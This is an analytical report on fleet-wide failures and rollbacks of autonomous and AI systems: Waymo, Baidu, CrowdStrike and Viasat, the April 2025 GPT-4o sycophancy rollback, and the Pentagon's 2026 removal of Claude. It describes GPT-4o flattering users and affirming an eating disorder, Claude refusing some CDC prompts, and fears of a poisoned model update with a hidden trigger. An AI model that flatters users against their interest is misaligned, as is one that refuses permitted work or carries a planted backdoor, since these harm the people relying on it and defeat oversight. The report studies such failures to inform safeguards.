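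The order didn't clear the streets quickly. The city received most of its reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo's policy was to take passengers to their destinations, so it hadn't canceled trips in progress, and a car stuck in a jam couldn't pull over on command. On the time condition, Waymo lost hours deciding to stop and then more time getting the cars to a safe state.

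It is debatable whether the waiting cars were in a safe state. The definition of a minimal risk condition is loose enough that a car stopped in a traffic lane may qualify. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* cites the outage as a reason to set a minimum standard for that condition. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman calls the stoppage an "operational management failure." That seems right but incomplete. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, but the designers had also made every car's safety depend on a small group of people.

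Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025. They called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### A recall that kept the cars on the road

That autumn, Waymo was also trying to correct a different fault without stopping its fleet. Its cars would slow or stop for a school bus that was letting children on or off, then drive past while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* attributes the fault to software that prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over staying still for the bus.

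According to Wilkins in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, Waymo updated all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17, then filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. The cars already had the new software by then, so the recall took none of them off the road.

Waymo's cars still passed school buses illegally after the fix. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by the time it wrote to NHTSA, five of them after Waymo assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars didn't get it until November 17. The violations in the new year are much stronger evidence. The count had reached 24 by mid-January, and the latest violation was on about January 12,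 according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry on January 23.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo had said that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could be true even if violations continued, but outsiders can't calculate their violation rate because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

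As a cheaper safeguard, the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were arriving and leaving, which would have disengaged the service for a few hours a day in a few places. The district was still asking for this in January. When a fault could kill a child, a limit like that makes sense until the fix has been shown to work, and Waymo would have lost only a small part of its business.

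### Mass stoppages in 2026

The best-documented mass stoppage of 2026 happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars had stopped. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars didn't pull over and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads.

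Police said no one was injured. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger said he spent nearly two hours in a stopped car while large trucks sped past on both sides. His calls to the number on the car's screen kept getting cut off. As in San Francisco, the channel for getting help failed when many people needed it.

The police blamed a "system failure." A recorded message in the cars mentioned a "network issue," and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a communication breakdown was the likely cause (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Baidu does not appear to have published an explanation. If Zhu is right, the cars lost their link and all stopped where they were, much like the Navy's drone boats off California in 2025. China then suspended new robotaxi licenses and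 barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). That limited how many cars the next failure could affect, but left those already on the road in service.

Waymo had more trouble in November 2026, and this time it stopped sooner. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway driving nationwide after California banned its cars from freeways. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson, 2026) says they had been struggling with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo disengaged only the freeway function, and its cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

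The next day, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck, and one blocked an intersection. On November 30 the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

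The Cruise car, the cars that passed school buses and those that ignored police signals all moved when they should have stayed still. The cars in the San Francisco outage and in Wuhan had the opposite fault. Companies that correct one of these faults with a general rule risk causing the other, because whether it is safe to stop depends on what is happening around the car.

### What carries over to military fleets

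Copies of the same software share its faults, and these cases show that they can also run into trouble at the same moment and depend on the same people for help. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times, so a few assistants can cover hundreds of them, but in a blackout they all need it at once. Military drones that meet the same jammer or the same unfamiliar terrain will also need help together, and armed forces hope to have each operator supervise many drones. A system that falls back on asking a person should therefore have a second fallback for when nobody answers. Commanders could also send out only as many vehicles as their operators could handle if every vehicle needed help at once.

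With military AI too, the people who see a fault may not have the power to stop the fleet. Cruise's remote staff could see and hear the crash, but they recorded it as a minor collision, and managers learned hours later that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Reports of the false Patriot tracks in Jordan in 2003 also stalled before reaching people who could act on them.

In other respects, robotaxi stoppages are much less serious than stoppages in a war would be. A parked taxi usually costs its owner a few fares, while a parked supply truck may leave a unit without ammunition. When a Waymo car stalled, a firefighter could walk up and move it. Nobody will do that for a vehicle stranded behind enemy lines, so the 4% of stoppages that may have needed manual retrieval would probably have meant lost vehicles there.

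Waymo could also update about 3,000 cars in 12 days because they return to depots and have good connections. In the 1991 Gulf War, corrected Patriot missile software took ten days to reach Dhahran. If a military's vehicles were scattered and their communications jammed, some might run the faulty version for weeks.

Above all, nobody was trying to make the robotaxis fail. An enemy who knew that a vehicle requests help at intersections where the traffic lights are out could cut the power on purpose. They could also overwhelm the operators with requests by scattering confusing objects along a road, without jamming any radios. The usual remedy is to have vehicles request help less often, but they would then make more decisions without human help in the places the enemy had prepared.

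California's DMV, a regulator outside the company, stopped Cruise's driverless cars in the state after Cruise's managers had declined to. The Pentagon reviews its own weapons, and its program offices have no equivalent of the DMV. The Pentagon could still borrow from San Francisco's proposals to the commission, which call for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and exercises to test them. For a drone squadron, such an exercise would mean cutting the link to every vehicle at once, since testing one vehicle at a time would miss the kind of failure that stopped Waymo's cars.

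## Rolling back a faulty update: GPT-4o, CrowdStrike and Viasat

After Waymo sent its cars new software to make them stop for school buses, some of them went on passing the buses illegally. New software can fail in new ways, so engineers often prefer to roll back to an earlier version whose behavior they know. A rollback needs four things, and they have to be ready before the fault appears:

- a stored copy of the earlier version, with the settings and data-processing code it ran with
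- evidence that this version still works with current data and connected software
- a channel that can deliver it to every machine
- a way to confirm that every machine is running it

The second is easy to overlook. Suppose a drone's recognition model reports objects by number. An update adds "ambulance" as number 7 and moves "truck" from 7 to 8, and the ground station's map software gets the same new list. If engineers then roll back the model but not the map software, every truck the model finds appears on the map as an ambulance.

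To confirm the change, each machine can compute a short fingerprint of the model file it has loaded and send it to headquarters. If 190 of 200 trucks report the right fingerprint, the other ten may be switched off, out of radio range or still running the faulty version, and headquarters can't tell which.

### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a learned model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could hurt them. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

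The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

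The tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive test results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Days since rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Rollout begins | 0 |
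| Friday, April 25 | Rollout is complete | 1 |
| Sunday, April 27 | Staff conclude from early use and feedback that the model is misbehaving | 3 |
| Late that night | OpenAI changes the system prompt | 3 |
| Monday, April 28 | Full rollback begins | 4 |
| About 24 hours later | Rollback is complete | 5 |

Detecting the fault took about three of the five days. Once staff were sure, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, within hours. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm. It also gave engineers time for the rollback, which took a day even though the model ran on the company's own servers, because they wanted to keep the service stable.

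Five days is quick for fixing a fault that mostly annoys people, but far too slow when someone with an eating disorder could act on a bad answer within minutes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though the company hasn't said how many received harmful advice.

The rollback also didn't change answers the faulty version had already given. With a military planning tool, staff could quickly trace five days of faulty plans only if each document recorded which version had produced it.

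OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try new versions first. It hadn't announced this update, but promised to announce even subtle ones in future. Announcements help detect faults because users who know a model has just changed have a reason to report odd answers.

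### CrowdStrike withdraws a file in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack. The software includes learned models, but the file that failed in July 2024 contained ordinary matching rules. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count (reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*).

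CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on a computer, when the program on each machine supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. The July 19 file contained the first rule that needed a specific value. The program crashed when it tried to read the missing item, and Windows crashed too because the program ran in the core of the operating system. Testers had missed the mismatch because their examples also accepted any value for the 21st item, and an automatic check had missed it because it was designed on the wrong assumption that all 21 would be supplied.

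Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it yet. The others had already saved it to disk, so they loaded it again when they restarted and crashed again, which kept them from downloading the corrected version. CrowdStrike had an earlier version that it knew worked, but to deliver it, the company needed the machines that the fault had disabled to be running. At first, someone had to repair each machine in person.

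| Time since release | What had recovered |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | Nothing yet, but CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file |
| 6 hours | 58% of disrupted hospital services |
| 48 hours | About 92% of disrupted hospital services |
| 3 days | CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods |
| Nearly 6 days | More than 97% of Windows machines running the software were online |
| Nearly 11 days | About 99% were online |

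The figures for all machines come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), which compares the number of machines online with the number a week earlier. They include machines that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was. For example, if the file had crashed a third of the machines, 3% still missing would mean 9% of the crashed ones were still down. The last figure does suggest a nearly full recovery, since the count normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

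*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports hospital figures gathered independently of CrowdStrike. Repeated scans of hospitals' internet services found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly concerned patient care, including some for fetal monitoring. The researchers inferred the cause from the timing and could see only services connected to the public internet. Hospitals may have repaired those before ordinary desktop computers, in which case full recovery took longer than the scans showed.

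### What staged release can catch

CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rule files went to every machine at once, regardless of that choice, so even customers running older versions could receive the faulty one.

CrowdStrike has since extended staged release to these files. Each new file goes to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, or "rings." After each step, engineers wait and gather data, then continue or roll back. If CrowdStrike had sent the July 19 file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

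OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but the trial didn't help. Flattery is harder to spot as a fault than a crashed computer, because users may give it a thumbs-up. Staged release limits the damage from a fault only if someone can recognize it in the first group to receive the update.

Detecting rare faults also requires a large first ring. If a fault shows up in one case out of 1,000, it takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people recognize only one in ten of the bad cases, it takes about 30,000 cases. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would supply that many conversations in under a minute, while a squadron of 20 drones that each identify 50 objects a day would take a month to make that many identifications.

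Armed forces often won't have a month to roll out an update. CrowdStrike sent out rule files quickly because attackers' methods change fast, and a military has the same reason to hurry when an enemy introduces a new decoy or mine. An enemy could even use a new decoy to provoke a rushed update. A reasonable compromise is to update a very small group of systems first, even in an emergency, since an hour's delay is enough to catch an update that crashes every system that installs it.

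### Viasat's modems and the stolen channel

OpenAI and CrowdStrike controlled their own update channels throughout. Viasat, a satellite internet provider, lost control of its management channel on February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An intruder got into the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the intruder then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect.

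Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline, many of them within about 45 minutes. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE, cites press reports in which US officials blamed the Russian military and a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications."

The modems weren't permanently broken, and a factory reset could restore them. Viasat repaired some over the air, but sending a new one was often quicker. By March 30, almost five weeks later, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors. The command had spread in less than an hour, but undoing it took weeks because, as with CrowdStrike, many of the affected devices could no longer be reached through the network.

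Checks on software updates wouldn't have prevented the Viasat attack. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used the normal update process or tampered with the modems' software. The attackers sent genuine commands from the right part of the network. Giving each drone its own secret key wouldn't help either if an enemy reached the console that holds all the keys.

Because Viasat's network was divided, the attack reached only one consumer section, which another company operated on Viasat's behalf, and did not affect Viasat's government customers on the same satellite. A military could similarly give each squadron a separate management channel, although it would then need several commands instead of one to stop the whole fleet.

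Another safeguard is to cap how many machines one console can change at a time. A cap of 1% of the fleet per hour would give the owners time to notice an attack, but a genuine rollback would take 100 hours. It may be better to store one approved earlier version in protected memory on every machine and limit the fleet-wide command to loading that version. An intruder could then force the fleet to use old software but couldn't disable the fleet entirely.

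Old software is risky because an enemy may know its weaknesses. Many devices block earlier versions for this reason, which can also prevent the owner from rolling back an update. The owner therefore has to replace the protected copy from time to time, preferably through a slower process that requires more than one person's approval.

### Updating models on ships, vehicles and isolated networks

ChatGPT's users got the earlier model without doing anything. A model on a ship, a vehicle or a classified network is harder to replace, and its maker may be unable to help. Anthropic told a court that it has no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The military therefore needs its own stored versions and people who can load them. It needs these even if it later replaces one company's model with another's, as Vincent's *DOD poised to move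 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported it was poised to do.

The Navy's Project AMMO, which uses underwater drones to find mines, shows how much faster updates have become. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that Domino Data Lab won a contract in April worth up to $99.7 million. Its software lets the Navy monitor how models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. An update used to take up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the earlier prototype project, found the same, according to the business news site Verdict.

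Updating more often allows faster corrections but also creates more chances for a mistake. If one update in 100 has a serious fault, a team that updates twice a year has a 2% chance of fielding at least one faulty update that year, compared with 39% for a team that updates 50 times. But each of those 50 updates probably changes less, which makes it easier to find the cause of a fault and roll the update back.

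There appears to be no public figure for how long a drone already at sea waits for its new model. The connection could be the slowest part. A 500-megabyte model would take about 17 hours to send over a satellite link that carries 64,000 bits per second. It would take 46 days over an underwater acoustic link at 1,000 bits per second, so in practice the drone has to surface or come back. If the drone already has the earlier version on board, a 200-bit command to switch back to it would take a fifth of a second over the same acoustic link.

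Keeping the earlier version on board is therefore the most useful preparation for a rollback at sea, but going back still means losing the update's improvements. If last week's update enabled the drones to recognize a new Iranian mine, the earlier version will miss it. The Navy would have to assign people to check the sonar images for that mine, or keep ships out of the area.

Some units may also have model versions that nobody else has. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) describes Navy trials of retrainable models for uncrewed vehicles with poor or no connectivity. If a crew retrains a model during a deployment, headquarters may have no copy of it, and the crew has to save the previous version itself.

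### Crews who install their own software

*Productionizing Data Science at Sea Capabilities* (McDonnell, Datte and Gizzi, 2025) describes another way for software to reach ships. In the pilot project, sailors write analysis tools, such as one that helps match weapons to targets. Engineers test each tool on a replica of the ship's computer environment, package it with the other software it needs and put it through security checks. They then add it to an online store called the Application Arsenal, where crews can download it when they want it.

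This avoids a failure like CrowdStrike's, since a bad version spreads only as fast as crews install it. The engineers also keep records of each version, so they should have an earlier one to return to. But each crew also has to decide to roll back. If engineers remove a faulty tool from the store, the copies already on ships keep running. The process has 16 steps, ending with installation, and none covers recalling a tool or confirming that every ship has removed it.

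A ship may be out of contact for weeks, so engineers could make each version of a tool expire after, say, 30 days unless the ship receives a renewal. A faulty version would then stop working even on ships that never got the recall notice. But an enemy who jams a ship's communications for 30 days can also disable tools that work properly. Expiry dates therefore suit tools that crews can do without, and are a poor choice for missile defense.

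### The Pentagon's September 2026 procedures

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now requires software teams to plan for rollback. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on September 8, covers all software that the department develops, buys or operates, except early research and prototypes. Teams must test this software against a common set of requirements, which must address "rollback/recovery mechanisms."

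Unlike the department's 2024 testing manual, the instruction doesn't exclude generative AI, so it also covers planning tools built on chatbot-style models.

Its section on AI requires teams to set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, meet them before deployment and monitor them continuously while the system is in use. This would help detect when a model starts missing mines, if someone knows where the mines are. It would have done little about the faulty GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's benchmarks didn't measure the behavior that went wrong.

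Teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets "used to generate or test software." Read literally, this requirement covers an AI tool that writes a drone's code, but perhaps not the recognition model on board. The onboard model's versions matter more for a rollback. The department may have meant to cover both, since the stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable.

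Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that developers remain accountable for the results. Suppliers must report critical security vulnerabilities within a deadline set by the department's chief information officer. This rule probably wouldn't require a supplier to report that a model had become worse at reading maps, because that isn't a security vulnerability.

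The instruction sets no time limit for a rollback and doesn't specify who orders one. It encourages frequent releases but doesn't appear to require staged ones. Teams can also apply for exceptions.

A team that stages its releases has to choose carefully which units get an update first. A training unit in California is the safest place to try a new mine-detection model, but the seabed and the mines there differ from those in the Strait of Hormuz. The team could next have a few drones in the strait run the new model alongside the old one, with crews acting only on the old model's results. Analysts would then check the sonar images on which the two models disagree. This takes extra computing power and analysts' time, and it would still miss any mine that both models overlook.

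## Removing Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's language model, Claude, from its systems because of a contract dispute. Nobody has reported that the model malfunctioned. The removal took about seven months and is the best public evidence of how long a military needs to withdraw a machine-learning system that its staff rely on in operations. The Pentagon wanted to stop using all of Anthropic's products, so rolling back to an earlier version of Claude would not have helped. It had to fit other companies' models into work that people had built around Claude.

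US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude also ran in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic told the court that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had only ever praised the model's performance, and the government didn't dispute this.

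The closest thing to a fault in the court record involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government later cited the episode in court, but the judge found no sign that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

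### The order and the phase-out

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused on February 26.

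On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth issued an order to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He also wrote that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

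The war with Iran began the next day. According to press reports, American forces used Claude in the campaign through Maven. Officials have acknowledged using AI in the campaign, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but there appears to be no official account of what Claude did. If the reports are right, commanders went to war using a model that their own department had just called a security risk, so they probably did not think it was giving dangerous answers.

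| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal, and the first civilian agencies block Claude | 0 |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | 6 |
| June 8 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements on classified systems | 101 |
| August 27 | The president's six months run out | 181 |
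| September 1 | The 180 days run out | 186 |
| September 10 | An official estimates that about 90% has moved | 195 |
| September 30 | Target date for the rest | 215 |

The March instruction required offices to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which dates the instruction a day later. The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which reports that models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were being tested.

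The September estimate came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters "about 90%" had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. At the average pace up to then, the last 10% would have taken another 22 days, so his target was plausible unless the remaining systems were the hardest to move. In October, the Pentagon reportedly said that its use of Claude had ended.

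Michael also said all the Maven work had moved "months ago," but BBC sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions while some units kept older tools that still called Claude. Michael had a reason to make the move sound smooth, and outsiders can't check what the BBC's sources saw. Settling the question would require an inventory of which model each installation is running, which the Pentagon hasn't published.

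The removal may not have covered all of Anthropic's models. The district court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April. The White House was discussing further work with the company around the same time.

Seven months is only a rough guide to how fast the Pentagon could have moved. It had little reason to hurry, because it was allowed six months and was fighting a war. A judge also blocked the February orders on March 26, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and a second legal basis for the removal remained in force. Nobody has said whether the lawsuits slowed the work.

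### What had to be replaced

Other models first had to be approved for classified work. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance before it could support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest level of federal cloud security approval for unclassified data. The cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests on each new Claude model, gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. A replacement needs the same kind of testing. The other companies had probably completed some of these steps already, which would help explain how the Pentagon made the change in much less than 18 months.

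The second task was rewriting prompts and workflows. People adjust their instructions until a model reliably produces what they want, and a different model may respond differently to the same words. Suppose a planning tool processes a report in five steps: it extracts place names, finds their coordinates, compares them with a list of protected sites, ranks the results and writes a summary. If Claude, after a year of adjustments, gets each step right 99.5% of the time, the chain works 97.5% of the time. If a new model starts at 98% per step, the chain works only 90% of the time, roughly quadrupling the number of faulty summaries.

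Checking for such errors takes less than seven months. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. A hypothetical office with 50 such steps would have 15,000 answers to check. At three minutes each, that would take 750 hours, or a little under a week for 20 people. This example suggests that approvals, contracts and contractors' schedules took up more of the seven months than testing did.

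Contractors' software was harder to deal with, because the Pentagon didn't control all of it and may not have known which software used Claude. Some contractors sold products that sent requests to Claude, and removing it from those means connecting another model and testing the result. Others had only used Claude to help build their products. It isn't obvious what "removing" it would mean there, since code that Claude helped write keeps working without it.

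Trade associations told the court that their members had to reengineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts and had "no clear guidance" on products that contained Claude's work. They described canceled contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray." The associations supported Anthropic in the case and had an interest in stressing the damage, but the problem they described was real because the March instruction applied to all defense contracts. The disruption also reached work outside the military, where one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

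People's habits changed last. Someone who has used a model every day knows which questions it answers well and where it tends to make mistakes, but that knowledge doesn't fully carry over to another model. In the first weeks after a switch, users may trust the new model where they shouldn't, or waste time checking answers that are usually right.

### Did the Pentagon lose anything?

Michael said the change had "been great." He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Users may well have thought so, but he was defending his own decision, and the comparison probably favored the replacements. The Pentagon had little reason to install new Claude models after February, so users were comparing the latest ChatGPT with an aging version of Claude.

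Users' preferences are also weak evidence of accuracy. People in OpenAI's small trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o too. A faster model may make checking worse if it gives analysts more to approve in the same time. A better comparison would test both models on the same past cases with known answers and count their errors, including civilian sites they failed to flag. The Pentagon has published no such comparison.

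The main testimony on the other side comes from an unnamed official interviewed by Vincent, who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude at home. The official blamed the government's setup more than its models. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, the official couldn't build agents, connect the model to other programs or use it inside an email inbox. Claude would have had the same limits there. Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over adding Claude to that platform when they fell out.

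There is no public evidence that the military permanently lost a capability by removing Claude. The evidence doesn't rule out a temporary loss in the spring, when Claude was being phased out, its replacements were still in testing, and the war had started.

Michael did concede that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company's model can fall behind its rivals. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from." The two statements could both be true, since several companies were selling comparable models but the Pentagon had only one in place for this work. A model that still needs months of approval and testing cannot serve as an emergency backup.

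### Who could have switched it off?

The government's case began with the fear that Anthropic would interfere during a battle. Michael described this risk on March 2 in a four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or change the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift," in which the model might get worse as Anthropic added new data.

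Two incidents contributed to this fear. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation when talking to a software supplier. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the judge found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

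Anthropic's answer was that it couldn't do what Michael described. Its head of public sector explained in a sworn declaration how the system works:

- Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.
- The model is static, so it doesn't learn or change by itself after that.
- Anthropic can't reach the installed model to alter it or shut it down, and can't see what users ask it.
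- To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

The two restrictions existed only in the contract. If an officer had broken them, Anthropic could not have switched Claude Gov off, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have known.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government was telling the district court that it feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern."

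A poisoned update is a more realistic danger than a remote shutdown, because the Pentagon's tests might miss the kind of hidden trigger that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. The judge noted that the government hadn't shown that its tests were inadequate, but her finding was about the evidence before her and doesn't prove that the tests would catch a well-hidden flaw.

Yet an employee or an intruder at any AI company could plant a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than comparable models. In the government's view, the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. The Pentagon could also have protected itself by keeping the version it had already tested and refusing new ones. That version would have been safe from tampering but increasingly out of date.

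Unlike Viasat's modems, a static model that the vendor can't reach has no remote channel for an intruder to take over. The tested version also stays the same, so the military can store a copy and go back to it. But if Claude had started giving dangerous advice, Anthropic couldn't have seen the problem or stopped it. NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, bans vendor shutdowns, which Anthropic had already told the courts it couldn't carry out on Pentagon systems.

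Claude Gov had a simple monitor that gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it. Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the monitor couldn't block a prompt or change the model's behavior. It could have helped with detection if someone in government was reading the scores, but there is no public account of whether anyone was. Because it scored only prompts, it might have missed a dangerous answer to a harmless question.

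### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth's formal decision of March 3 relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She read the law as addressing hidden attacks, not open disagreements about contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It hadn't seriously considered milder measures, and the risk analysis came from Michael, although the department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

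Lin went further and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent the day after the designation was final, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers. She repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so her ruling did not require it to keep Claude.

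The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Its definition of a supply chain risk includes acts that manipulate a system to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. On September 25, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under this law. Bot Mutiny reports that the court held the department had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security.

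The decision depended on whether a supplier must have bad intentions to count as a risk. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority reasoned that to "manipulate" can simply mean to control skillfully and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow, so the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors." She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, calls the precedent troubling.

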